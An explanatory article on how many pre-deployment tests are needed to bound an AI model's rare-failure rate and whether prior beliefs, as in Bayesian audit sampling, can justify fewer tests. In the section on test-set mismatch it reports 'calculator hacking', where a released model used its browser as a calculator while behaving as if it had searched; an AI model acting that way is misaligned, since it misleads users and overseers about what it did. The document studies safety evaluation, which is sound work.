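# When prior beliefs about a model's safety can justify less testing before release

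## How many tests a rare failure demands, and what a prior belief changes

In pre-deployment testing, a developer runs an AI model on a collection of inputs before the public can use it, checks the outputs for a specified failure, such as instructions for making a poison or the deletion of a customer's database, and then decides whether to release the model, repair it or keep testing. Each test takes computing time and often human attention, so developers need a way to tell how much testing is enough. That depends partly on what they already believe. A company whose last five models behaved well has some reason to expect the same of the sixth, and financial auditors with comparable reasons examine fewer of a client's transactions. People disagree about how far such an expectation may shorten the testing of an AI model, though the underlying arithmetic is old and simple.

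### What counts as a test and as a failure

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real, anonymised ChatGPT conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Each reply is one test. Another model, the grader, checked the reply for 20 categories of misbehaviour, and a reply it flagged counts as a failure. After the release of GPT-5.4, the grader found harassment in about 63 of every 100,000 replies to real users and self-harm content in about 4.

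The *failure rate* is the probability that one use of the model, drawn from a stated range of uses, produces the specified failure. The *target rate* is the highest failure rate at which the developer will release the model.

Both rates depend on what counts as one test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, basing each on the previous reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. Kaur also cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response worse than a reference refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, so readers of the card cannot work out how often a single response was harmful, which is the figure that matters to a user.

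The unit matters even more for agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four stages. Evaluators start the agent ten times at each stage, and it never gets through. They want 97.5 percent confidence that the agent has at most a 1 in 100 chance of completing the whole task. The forty failures support that claim for a campaign of up to 169 attempts if every unsuccessful attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress.

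Rare failures make extensive testing necessary. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, while models in public use process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure that occurs once in a million queries happens a thousand times daily, but an evaluation of a thousand queries has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of detecting it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a rarer kind of prompt, which an evaluation of a million prompts would probably miss but which would still appear about a hundred times in ten billion.

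### Counting clean tests

Suppose a model has failure rate p. It gets through one test without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. A series of tests with no observed failure is a *clean result*. The developer wants clean results to be unlikely when the model is too dangerous to release, and the usual standard, 95 percent confidence, demands that a model right at the target rate come through clean no more than 5 percent of the time:

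(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For a target failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the developer needs 2,995 clean tests. The logarithm of 0.05 (−2.9957) divided by the logarithm of 0.999 (−0.0010005) is 2,994.2, which rounds up to 2,995. A model that fails at exactly the target rate has just under a 5 percent chance of passing all of them, and a worse model has an even smaller chance. The standard therefore keeps the chance of a *false pass*, a clean result from a model whose failure rate is above the target, below 5 percent.

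The formula does not depend on the subject matter. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) arrives at the same 2,995 for software that reads financial paperwork. Kaur lists 299 tests for a target failure rate of 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000, so a target ten times stricter requires about ten times as many tests. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses would pass every test in a set of that size 59 percent of the time.

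For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3, so the number of tests needed is roughly n = 3/p. This is the *rule of three*. It gives 3,000 tests for the target of 1 in 1,000, which is close enough for planning. After n tests with no failures, the tester can also use the rule to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. The exact upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives for small clinical trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes it as the method regulators require when a drug trial has found no cases of a particular side effect.

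### What the count takes for granted

The count of 2,995 holds only if the tests are independent, come from the uses that matter, and are graded by a scorer that recognises failures. Each condition is hard to meet with language models.

Test writers often produce prompts in families by rewording a template, and a model that handles one prompt in a family will tend to handle the rest. The standard correction is to divide the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 2,995 prompts provide about as much information as 880 independent ones. Kaur, who works through this case, calls the correction a first approximation, but prompts correlated in this way certainly provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

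A clean result on one kind of input puts no limit on failures elsewhere unless something links the two. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Testing on real conversations helps, but the resulting predictions can still be far off. The largest error that Williams and colleagues made for GPT-5.4 concerned what they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Their tests predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the released model produced 35.2. They attributed most of the gap to differences between the test environment and the live product.

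An imperfect grader changes the number of tests needed. If it misses half of all failures, a model that fails once in 1,000 uses will be flagged once in 2,000, and the developer needs 5,990 clean tests to support the original claim. A prior belief does not correct any of these faults, and the calculations that follow depend on all three assumptions.

### Adding a prior

Ninety-five percent confidence means that the testing procedure catches a bad model at least 95 times in 100. It does not give the probability that this particular model meets the target. To calculate that probability, the tester must start with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the failure rate stated before these tests, and update it on the results using Bayes' rule. The updated distribution is the *posterior*.

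A Beta distribution is a convenient prior. It has two parameters, a and b, and its density at failure rate p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). After r failures in n tests, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + r, b + n − r). The case that matters here is a = 1 with no failures. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density, proportional to (1 − p)^(b−1), by the probability of n clean tests, (1 − p)^n. The product is proportional to (1 − p)^(b+n−1), so the posterior is Beta(1, b + n). The posterior probability that the failure rate exceeds p is therefore (1 − p)^(b+n).

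That is the classical expression with n replaced by b + n. To be 95 percent sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, the tester needs b + n to reach 2,995, however that total is split between b and n. With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the tester needs 2,994 clean tests. With Beta(1, 2001), the tester needs 994. A tester who started with a uniform prior would hold exactly Beta(1, 2001) after 2,000 clean tests, so relative to the uniform prior, Beta(1, 2001) replaces 2,000 clean tests. That number is its *equivalent prior sample*.

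| Starting point | Clean tests needed | Belief, before testing, that the model meets the target | Chance that a model failing 1 use in 500 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior (classical count) | 2,995 | none stated | 0.25% |
| Uniform prior, Beta(1, 1) | 2,994 | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| Prior worth 2,000 tests, Beta(1, 2001) | 994 | 86.5% | 13.7% |

A developer who adopts Beta(1, 2001) is already 86.5 percent sure, before the first test, that the model is good enough. Adding 994 tests is reasonable if that confidence is well founded. If it isn't, a model that fails at twice the target rate has about a one in seven chance of passing, compared with about one in 400 under the full number of tests. Without the prior, 994 clean tests support only a bound of about 1 in 330 on the failure rate.

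Translating a belief into a number of tests shows how strong the belief is. Greenland (2006), in *Bayesian Perspectives for Epidemiological Research*, recommends writing priors as "data equivalents" because researchers who see how much data their opinion amounts to may moderate it. The translation is exact only when a equals 1. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, use a different count, in which Beta(a, b) amounts to a events in a + b trials, and one of their examples shows that a small total can be misleading. An older contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan, caused serious reactions in about 15 of 10,000 patients. A new one had caused none in 167, so the rule of three bounds its risk at 1.8 percent. Winkler and colleagues then suppose a prior whose mean equals the old risk, with a 95 percent chance that the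 new risk is below 0.75 percent. This prior, Beta(0.042, 27.96), amounts to only 28 patients on their count, yet it lowers the bound to 0.11 percent. Reaching that bound by the rule of three would have taken about 2,500 more patients without a reaction. The prior has this effect because its small first parameter concentrates probability near zero, and a result with no reactions then removes nearly all the rest.

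Even priors that statisticians offer as neutral require different numbers of tests. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is a standard choice for people who want to assume very little. In the running example, it requires about 1,920 clean tests, a third fewer than the uniform prior.

Winkler and colleagues conclude that testers should choose a prior that reflects what they know. A uniform prior puts half its probability on failure rates above 50 percent, which hardly anyone would believe of a product close to release. They add that deliberate caution can backfire. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8 percent under the cautious upper bound on false positives, but 5.3 percent under their best estimate. This second argument carries less weight for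 AI releases, where overestimating the failure rate delays the launch rather than causing a missed diagnosis. The first argument still holds, but it supports an informative prior only for a developer who has the information.

### Where belief enters the testing

Most uses of belief in testing are uncontroversial, including using it to choose where to test. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) keep a Beta distribution for every prompt in a test set and next run whichever prompt should reduce their uncertainty most. On two sets of agent tasks, this method needed 43 to 44 percent fewer outputs than spreading tests evenly across prompts. The saving comes from the choice of prompts and requires no data from other models. It disappeared on a set of harmful requests where the model reacted to nearly every prompt in the same way, so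 the technique may offer little where failures are very rare.

Extending testing after a failure raises the risk of a false pass. Suppose a developer plans 2,995 tests, meets one failure, and continues to 4,742, the number that suffices for a plan allowing one failure from the start. The second chance to pass raises that risk from 5 to about 7.6 percent for a model whose failure rate is just above the target. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to avoid this problem for a related quantity, the probability that the next output will show a kind of failure not seen so far. Its method recomputes an upper bound on that probability after every output, and the guarantee holds however often the developer checks the bound and whenever testing stops. The method needs no prior over the failure rate.

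The dispute is about cutting the total number of tests, which a developer does by counting evidence from outside the test series towards the target, as Beta(1, 2001) does. Other formulas also allow this. Kaur derives the evidence a clean result must supply from the harm of releasing an unsafe model relative to that of a needless delay, and from the prior odds that the model is unsafe. Suppose a wrong release is a hundred times as bad as a delay, and the tests must distinguish an unsafe failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from a safe one of 1 in 2,000. At even odds, the developer needs 9,204 clean tests. If the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 to 10, the requirement falls to 4,602.

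Recent work on evaluating language models has mostly avoided strong priors. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, rank models with a uniform prior. They suggest that results from an older version could serve as the prior for a newer one, but leave a full study to future work. In their simulations, a weak prior of this kind improved the early rankings, while one built on sixteen earlier trials per question made the rankings worse once there were more results for the new version. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, give their prior the weight of two observations, so after 31 results it supplies only 6.1 percent of the estimate. Raising the weight to 32 observations increased their prediction error from 0.200 to 0.229. They derived the prior's starting value from more than 17 million public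 test responses, but it did no better on average than starting at one half. Williams and colleagues use the Jeffreys prior, mainly so that a count of zero doesn't produce an estimate of zero. Their samples number in the hundreds of thousands, so the prior hardly affects their other estimates. Long (2025), in *Position*, argues for building priors from expert knowledge and carrying each round's posterior into the next round, but gives no worked example.

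These experiments with heavier priors covered ordinary success rates and a few dozen trials. None used a prior equivalent to thousands of clean tests for a failure that almost never happens, so they don't show whether a developer could be justified in using one. There are four competing views on that question: a justified belief should count in full, only the part an assessor can defend should count, a model resembling one already assessed can be tested less, and the decision should rest on test results alone.

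## The case for counting justified beliefs in full: how auditors do it

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's financial statements are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or fraud large enough to mislead people who rely on the statements. Large companies record too many transactions to check them all, so the auditor examines a sample. The arithmetic is the same as for testing a model for rare failures. If the auditor can tolerate misstatement in 5 percent of items and wants 95 percent assurance, the exact formula requires 59 items with no misstatements, and the rule of three requires 60. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, also uses 60 in its example.

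Auditors usually know something about a client before they begin. They may have audited it the year before or studied its controls, which are the procedures a company uses to catch its own errors, such as requiring a second signature on large payments. Some statisticians in the profession argue that such knowledge should count in full, as a prior, provided the auditor can justify it. Derks (2023) makes this case at length in a doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Benefits for Auditing*. Its central chapter first appeared in 2021 as *Priors in a Bayesian audit*, a journal article Derks wrote with four colleagues.

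### What the standards allow

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which national bodies then adopt. ISA 330 covers the auditor's response to risk. Its British edition, the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 330 (Revised July 2017)* (2022), requires auditors to obtain more persuasive evidence the higher they assess the risk, and the amount of testing generally rises too. ISA 530, on sampling, permits smaller samples for low-risk clients. Auditors who use statistical sampling must evaluate the results with probability theory, but, as Derks points out, the standard allows either classical or Bayesian methods.

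Derks notes that firms already use smaller samples for clients they judge to be low-risk. Under classical statistics, the auditor looks up a smaller number in the firm's manual, and nobody can trace how knowledge of the client led to that number. With a prior, auditors have to write down both the information and how they turned it into a distribution, so a colleague, the client or a regulator can object to either. Derks thinks clients would benefit too, because they could see which of their controls justified a smaller sample and point out others that might.

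The prior also saves work. *Performing more transparent and efficient audits using Bayesian statistics* (Nyenrode Business University, 2023), a summary of the thesis for a general audience, describes an auditor who hardly uses findings from earlier years and examines 299 items to show that misstatement is at most 1 percent.

The standards attach conditions to any reduction. An auditor who assumes that a control works must test it, and asking the client's staff about it is not enough. If the control hasn't changed, the auditor may rely on an earlier test but must repeat it at least every third audit. However low the assessed risk, the auditor must also do some substantive testing (direct checks of the figures) on every material class of transactions. The FRC edition explains that this minimum exists because the auditor's risk assessment may be wrong and managers can override controls.

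In August 2026 the IAASB proposed removing that minimum, according to the Australian standard-setter's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (AUASB, 2026). Auditors could rely on tests of controls alone where the inherent risk is not at the higher end, the risk is not a "significant" one and the controls reduce it to an acceptably low level. In exchange, they would have to document more and reconsider at the end whether their evidence is sufficient. Comments close on 15 December 2026, according to the IAASB's *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*, and the IAASB aims to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2027, according to its work plan (2026). The change would bring the rules closer to Derks's position, since a sufficiently well-supported belief could replace direct testing altogether, although the auditor would still have to support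 that belief with tests of the controls.

### The audit risk model

Auditors commonly reason about these reductions with the *audit risk model*:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement arises, before any controls act on it. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to catch it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's work then misses it. The product of the three, audit risk, is the chance that a material misstatement arises and gets past both the controls and the auditor. Auditors can't change a client's inherent risk or control risk, so they estimate those two, set the audit risk they will accept, often 5 percent, and calculate the highest detection risk that keeps audit risk within that limit.

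The PCAOB standard gives an example that splits detection risk into two parts, because auditors also use analytical procedures, such as comparing this year's sales with last year's. Suppose the auditor sets inherent risk at 100 percent, expects controls to stop half of all material misstatements, and expects the analytical procedures to miss 30 percent of what remains. The auditor can then accept a 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33 percent, chance that the sample will miss a material misstatement. At a tolerable rate of 5 percent, that takes 22 clean items instead of 59. The standard also tabulates sixteen combinations of control risk and analytical risk, and in five of them the auditor may not need a sample. The PCAOB cautions that the model leaves out some factors and is meant to help with planning.

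Multiplying the risks in this way gives exactly the same result as Bayes' rule for one family of priors. After n clean items, a Beta(1, b) prior leaves a probability of (1 − p)^b × (1 − p)^n that the error rate exceeds p. The first factor is the prior probability that the rate exceeds p, which corresponds to inherent risk times control risk. The second is the chance that all n items are clean when the error rate is exactly p, which corresponds to detection risk. Auditors who multiply their risks are therefore already acting as if they held a Beta(1, b) prior, and Derks asks them to acknowledge it.

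### Five ways to build a prior

Derks works through five sources for a prior, assuming in each case a tolerable misstatement of 5 percent, 95 percent assurance and no errors in the sample. The beliefs in the third column follow from the priors.

| Source of the prior | Prior | Belief, before sampling, that misstatement is within 5% | Clean items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | Beta(1, 1) | 5% | 58 |
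| 60% probability that misstatement is intolerable | Beta(1, 9.96) | 40% | 49 |
| Reduction set by the firm's audit guide | Beta(1, 27) | 75% | 32 |
| Last year's audit at weight 0.6 | Beta(1, 35.8) | 84% | 23 |
| Regression on peer companies | Normal, mean 1.9%, standard deviation 5%, limited to 0–100% | 59% | 50 |

The uniform prior suits a new client about whom the auditor knows nothing. It is pessimistic, since it gives a 95 percent probability to intolerable misstatement, so an auditor who thinks the accounts are more likely bad than good can still test nine fewer items than it would require. In Derks's example, software checks the entries in a client's ledger, but on busy days an employee can switch it off to process orders faster. The control is critical for 60 percent of sales transactions, so on those days 60 percent go unchecked. Derks turns this into a 60 percent probability that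 misstatement exceeds 5 percent, and solves (1 − 0.05)^b = 0.6 to get b = 9.96. The calculation is correct, but the step before it is weak, because the share of transactions that nobody checked is not the probability that more than 5 percent of them are wrong.

The stated 60 percent also determines the sample size only because Derks assumes a Beta distribution with its peak at zero. Suppose instead that the auditor assigns a 60 percent probability to an error rate just above 5 percent and a 40 percent probability to a rate of 4 percent. After 49 items without errors, the probability of intolerable misstatement would still be about 47 percent, because a sample that small hardly distinguishes 4 percent from 5 percent.

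Derks derives one prior from the sample sizes in an audit guide. The guide prescribes 58 items when inherent and control risk are both high and 32 when both are medium. The difference is 26 items (the thesis prints 27), so the reduction is equivalent to counting 26 unexamined items as free of misstatement, and the matching prior is Beta(1, 27). An auditor who follows the guide and uses the smaller sample therefore has to be 75 percent sure, before examining any items, that misstatement is tolerable. The calculation shows what the guide assumes but doesn't justify it.

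Last year's audit gives the largest saving. The auditor found no errors in 58 items, which took a uniform prior to a posterior of Beta(1, 59). Reusing that posterior unchanged would leave nothing to test this year, so Derks scales it down by a *discount weight*, f, between 0 and 1. A posterior of Beta(α, β) from last year becomes this year's prior:

Beta(1 + (α − 1)f, 1 + (β − 1)f).

In the example, 60 percent of the customers, products, quantities and prices match last year's, so f is 0.6. The 58 clean items count as 34.8, the prior is Beta(1, 35.8), and 23 new items are enough. In 1989, van Batenburg and Kriens proposed starting from last year's posterior, and Derks adopts their idea.

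For the last prior, Derks simulates 100 companies in the client's industry, fits a line relating their cost of sales to their sales, and uses the line to predict the client's costs. The client booked costs 1.9 percent higher than the prediction, and the typical prediction error is about 5 percent of the client's costs. Those two figures become the mean and standard deviation of a normal prior over the rate of misstatement. This prior reduces the sample by only eight items, fewer than the 60 percent prior, even though it gives a higher probability that the accounts are acceptable. Its most likely value is 1.9 percent rather than zero, so items without errors fit it less well. Derks concedes that a prior of this kind needs stronger justification than the others. One difficulty is that companies' costs differ for many legitimate reasons, so the scatter around the line is a poor measure of misreporting.

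### How far audit manuals let samples shrink

Auditors differ widely in how much weight they give a favourable assessment. Derks reproduces a comparison that divides each audit manual's largest sample, used for the riskiest clients, by its smallest. The result is 2.7 at a Dutch public body, 3 at a European public body and at a second-tier Dutch firm, 8 at the Dutch tax and customs authority, and 15 at an office of one of the four largest accounting firms. The audit software described on Thomson Reuters' *Risk factor* page has a range similar to that of the more cautious manuals. Its multiplier, which takes the place of the 3 in the rule of three, falls from 3.0 when the auditor rates both relevant risks high to 0.9 when the auditor rates both low, so samples shrink by a factor of about 3.3.

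A factor of 15 cuts a sample of about 59 items to 4. If 5 percent of the client's items are wrong, the four sampled items are all correct 81 percent of the time, and even if 20 percent are wrong, this still happens 41 percent of the time. Such a sample can only confirm what the auditor already thinks. For it to give 95 percent assurance, the auditor must have been about 94 percent sure beforehand. By the same calculation, a factor of 2.7 requires the auditor to have been about 85 percent sure.

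Both figures could be right for particular clients. But the same standards govern the firms, and their manuals still differ by more than a factor of five in how much a low-risk rating reduces testing. This supports Derks's complaint that the present method is opaque. It also makes auditing a weaker precedent for any particular reduction, because a developer could cite auditors' practice to justify dividing its number of tests by 3 or by 15. In the running example, with a target failure rate of 1 in 1,000, dividing by 15 would leave about 200 tests, and a model whose failure rate was exactly at the target would pass them all 82 percent of the time.

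### From last year's audit to an earlier model

The discount weight can be applied directly to AI, where it strongly affects how many new tests are needed. Suppose a developer started from a uniform prior, ran 3,000 clean tests on a model's predecessor, and now gives those tests a weight of 0.6. They count as 1,800 tests, so the prior for the new model is Beta(1, 1801), and 1,194 clean tests of the new model raise the second parameter to the required 2,995.

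| Discount weight | Prior for the new model | Clean tests needed | Chance that a model failing 1 use in 500 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(1, 1) | 2,994 | 0.25% |
| 0.3 | Beta(1, 901) | 2,094 | 1.5% |
| 0.6 | Beta(1, 1801) | 1,194 | 9.2% |
| 0.9 | Beta(1, 2701) | 294 | 56% |

A developer who did this at every release would run about 1,200 tests on each new model indefinitely. Tests of the original model would still count towards the assessment of its second successor, at a weight of 0.36.

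The 0.6 in the audit came from an overlap, and a developer might try to justify the same figure by finding that 60 percent of the new model's uses resemble its predecessor's. The overlap gives roughly the right number of tests in one situation, when the developer knows that the model never fails in the familiar uses and draws all the tests from the new ones. The new uses, which make up the other 40 percent, can then have a failure rate of up to 1 in 400 before the overall rate exceeds 1 in 1,000. Ruling out a higher rate there takes 1,197 clean tests, almost exactly the 1,194 that the formula gives. But if the developer draws the 1,194 tests from all uses alike, only about 480 of them fall on the new ones, and a model that fails there once in 400 uses has a 30 percent chance of passing.

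The developer knows much less than this. The predecessor's 3,000 clean tests show only that its own failure rate was probably below 1 in 1,000. An invoice to the same customer for the same product at the same price is in an important sense the same transaction as last year's, but retraining may have changed how the model responds to a familiar prompt. An overlap in uses therefore can't justify a weight of 0.6 by itself. The developer would need a record of earlier pairs of models, tested on the same uses with the same grader, in which the older model's failure rate predicted the newer one's well enough for a test of the older model to be worth at least 0.6 of a test of the newer one. It would also need reason to think that the latest change in training was no more disruptive than the changes in that record.

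Auditing standards are stricter on this point than Derks. In the FRC edition of ISA 330, last year's substantive tests provide "little or no audit evidence for the current period" in most cases. The exceptions are for evidence about matters that have not fundamentally changed, such as a legal opinion on the structure of a financial product, and the auditor must check this year that the evidence is still relevant. The *Summary of Conforming Amendments SSA 315 (Revised 2021)*, from Singapore's accountancy body, ISCA, applies a similar condition to all information from previous audits. A client's books for a new year would not normally qualify for ISA 330's exceptions, and a retrained model seems even less likely to.

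The standards let auditors rely more on old tests of controls. The nearest equivalent of controls at an AI developer is the process that produces its models, such as the filtering of training data, the safety training and the reviews before release. Under the auditors' rules, a developer could rely on a process that it had tested directly and had not changed since, but could give little weight to the last model's clean results. It also could not infer from those results that the process works. Under ISA 330, a sample without misstatements provides no evidence that the client's controls work, since the sample may be clean for other reasons.

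Derks, Mensink and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that auditors find it hard to decide how far to discount old data and to justify that decision. So that auditors don't have to choose the weight by hand, they propose a normalised power prior, which gives the weight its own probability distribution and updates it with the current sample. In their demonstration, the method made audits more efficient over time. It would help less with very rare failures, because clean tests provide little evidence about how alike two models are. If a developer starts by treating every weight from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 1,194 clean tests of the new model raise the average weight only from 0.5 to 0.6, so the answer still depends mostly on the developer's initial assumption about the weight.

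### Objections and replies

The oldest objections are to the audit risk model itself. Cushing and Loebbecke, and separately Kinney, argued in 1983 that its components influence one another, so auditors should not multiply them as if they were independent. If an auditor rates inherent risk and control risk at 50 percent each, the product is 25 percent. The sample can then have a 20 percent chance of missing a material misstatement, and 32 items are enough, as in Derks's audit guide. But if the same careless management causes both the errors and the failure to catch them, the combined risk could be as high as 50 percent, and the auditor needs 45 items. Developers face the same problem when they train a content filter on the same examples as the model it guards, because the filter will tend to miss the requests that the model also handles badly.

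Derks replies that the model is widely accepted in practice and that the thesis only builds on it, which doesn't answer the objection. A better reply is that the Bayesian method doesn't need the two components, because the auditor can state a prior for the combined risk directly. A combined risk of 50 percent gives Beta(1, 13.5) and the same 45 items. The auditor still has to judge how far the risks overlap, but that judgement is no longer hidden in a multiplication.

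Evidence can also enter a prior twice. Derks recommends combining several sources so that each reduces the sample further. An auditor who combined the reduction from the audit guide with the discounted results of last year would have 26 plus 34.8 equivalent items, more than the whole requirement, and would examine nothing. If the auditor had rated the client's risk as medium partly because last year's sample was clean, the same 58 items would have counted twice, once through the rating and again through the discounted results. A developer makes this mistake when it cites both the previous model's clean tests and its confidence in its safety training, if that confidence comes from the same tests. Bayes' rule allows each piece of evidence to count only once, so the mistake is in how the rule is applied. An explicit prior makes the mistake easier to find, because a reviewer can check where each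 source came from, which isn't possible with a bare rating of "low risk".

Derks admits that justifying a prior takes effort, which is worthwhile only if it is less than the effort of the tests it saves. The thesis gives the example of an auditor checking indoor air quality in offices around the world. If air quality correlates with energy use, and the auditor already has the energy figures, working out a prior may be cheaper than flying to more buildings. If the offices were all nearby, the auditor could fall back on the uniform prior. To reduce the effort, Derks has released free software with a function, *auditPrior*, that converts audit information, such as information from the audit risk model or an earlier sample, into a prior. For AI models, whether a prior is worth justifying depends on the kind of test. When a model writes single replies and another model grades them, running 1,800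 extra tests may take less work than making a credible argument for leaving them out. The argument is worth more for long agent tasks or probing by human experts, where each test may take hours.

A more serious worry is that an auditor can choose a prior to get the conclusion they want. In Derks's own figures, the 95 percent upper bound on misstatement after 30 clean items is 9.2 percent with no prior information, 7.2 percent with the 60 percent prior, 6.6 percent with the regression, 5.1 percent with the audit guide and 4.5 percent with last year's audit. Only the last is below the limit of 5 percent. An auditor who looked at the sample first could pick that prior and pass the client.

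Derks's remedy is a sensitivity analysis, in which the auditor repeats the calculation with other priors and reports whether the conclusion changes. This shows how the conclusion depends on the prior but can't settle whether the prior is sound. For any prior that saves tests, the conclusion will change under a uniform prior, which would have required the tests that were skipped. In the running example, 1,194 clean tests with a uniform prior support a bound of about 1 in 400 rather than 1 in 1,000.

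The Bayes factor measures how much the tests add to the prior. Derks, de Swart and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Approach to Audit Evidence*, recommend it as a measure of the evidence in an audit sample. It is the probability of the sample results if misstatement is tolerable, divided by their probability if it isn't, and it equals the factor by which the sample multiplies the odds that misstatement is tolerable. With Beta(1, 1801), the odds that the model meets the target are about 5 to 1 before testing and 19 to 1 after, so the 1,194 tests multiply the odds by only about 3.8. The Bayes factor depends partly on the shape of the prior, but a reader who sees it beside the posterior can tell that much of the assurance came from the prior.

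Stating the prior before the tests prevents the crudest manipulation, and the standards add a duty to abandon a belief that the sample contradicts. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor who finds more misstatement than the risk assessment implied should revise the assessment and consider changing the other tests that relied on it. Similarly, a developer whose model failed a test in the reduced series would update the prior with that result, and would also reconsider the discount weight and every other reduction that used it.

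### Who holds the belief

These replies depend on the prior being set by someone reasonably disinterested who wants to get it right. In an external audit, that person is the auditor, who is formally independent of the client. The client still pays the auditor's fee and benefits from a smaller sample, but the auditor did not prepare the accounts. An AI developer that sets its own prior also built the model and chose the tests, and it earns money sooner if it needs fewer of them.

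In an audit, the client's managers are in the developer's position. They often know more about the accounts than the auditor does, and they may sincerely believe that their controls are excellent, but the standards don't let the auditor reduce a sample on their word. The auditor has to inspect the controls or repeat some of the work, and the FRC edition warns that confirmations from parties related to the client may be less reliable. The auditors' case for counting a belief in full therefore applies to beliefs that an outsider has formed and tested. A developer's prior would have the same standing only if someone outside the company had examined the evidence for it and accepted the discount weight.

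A misplaced belief also matters more when the failure is rarer. In Derks's example, being about 84 percent sure that a client's misstatement is within 5 percent takes the place of checking 35 items. Being equally sure that a model fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes the place of 1,800 tests. An auditor who returns to a client each year examines more of its books and may find errors fairly soon if they occur at a rate of 5 percent. A developer that wrongly believes its model meets a target of 1 in 1,000 can run hundreds of tests without seeing a failure that would correct the belief.

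## The case for counting only the part of a belief that can be defended

Every prior in Derks's examples gives a probability to every possible rate of misstatement, although the auditor has grounds for only one or two of those probabilities and takes the rest from a convenient formula. Engineers who assess safety software for nuclear plants faced the same problem. They let an assessor use only statements that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90 percent sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000". They then work out the worst conclusion compatible with those statements. They call this method *conservative Bayesian inference* and developed it largely at the Centre for Software Reliability at City, University of London.

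### The protection software at Sizewell B

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues first stated the method in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (2011). Their work grew out of the licensing of the British nuclear reactor Sizewell B in the early 1990s. Software ran the reactor's primary protection system, which was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). The industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a stronger reliability claim could be made for a simpler hardware backup, and the regulators accepted the system on that basis. Extensive testing after licensing supported the 1 in 1,000 figure.

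Bishop and colleagues recall that people at one stage seemed to reason that they were fairly confident of a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, so it was cautious enough to treat 1 in 1,000 as true. Their paper examines whether that can ever be justified. Before any testing, it hardly can. If an expert sees a probability x that the failure rate exceeds y, the worst case is that a system exceeding y fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand could then be as high as x + y − xy. To get this down to 1 in 1,000, the expert would have to be 99.91 percent sure that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000.

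A few tests help a great deal, because a system that fails every time cannot pass even one. An expert who is 90 percent sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 2,000 can claim a rate of only about 1 in 10 before testing. After 50 clean tests the expert can claim about 1 in 780, and after 100, about 1 in 1,120.

### The worst case, step by step

Those figures give the chance that the next demand fails. A developer with a target failure rate instead needs to know how sure it can be that the model meets the target. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) prove the worst-case answer in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Suppose the assessor can defend a probability t that the failure rate is at most e, where e is below the target rate p. As before, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each failure rate x by (1 − x)^n after n clean tests.

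The proof divides the possible rates into three ranges: up to e, between e and p, and above p. Whatever curve the assessor might have in mind, a single well-chosen point in each range gives the same posterior, so only three points need considering. Any probability between e and p counts in the model's favour, because a model in that range meets the target. But the assessor has not claimed that any probability lies there, so the worst case moves all of it above p. That leaves a probability of t somewhere up to e and 1 − t somewhere above p. For a model that meets the target, the worst position is e itself, since a clean result is least likely there and therefore does least to confirm it. For a model that misses the target, the worst position is just above p, where it has the best chance of passing. The assessor's confidence that the model meets the target is therefore at least

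t(1 − e)^n / [t(1 − e)^n + (1 − t)(1 − p)^n].

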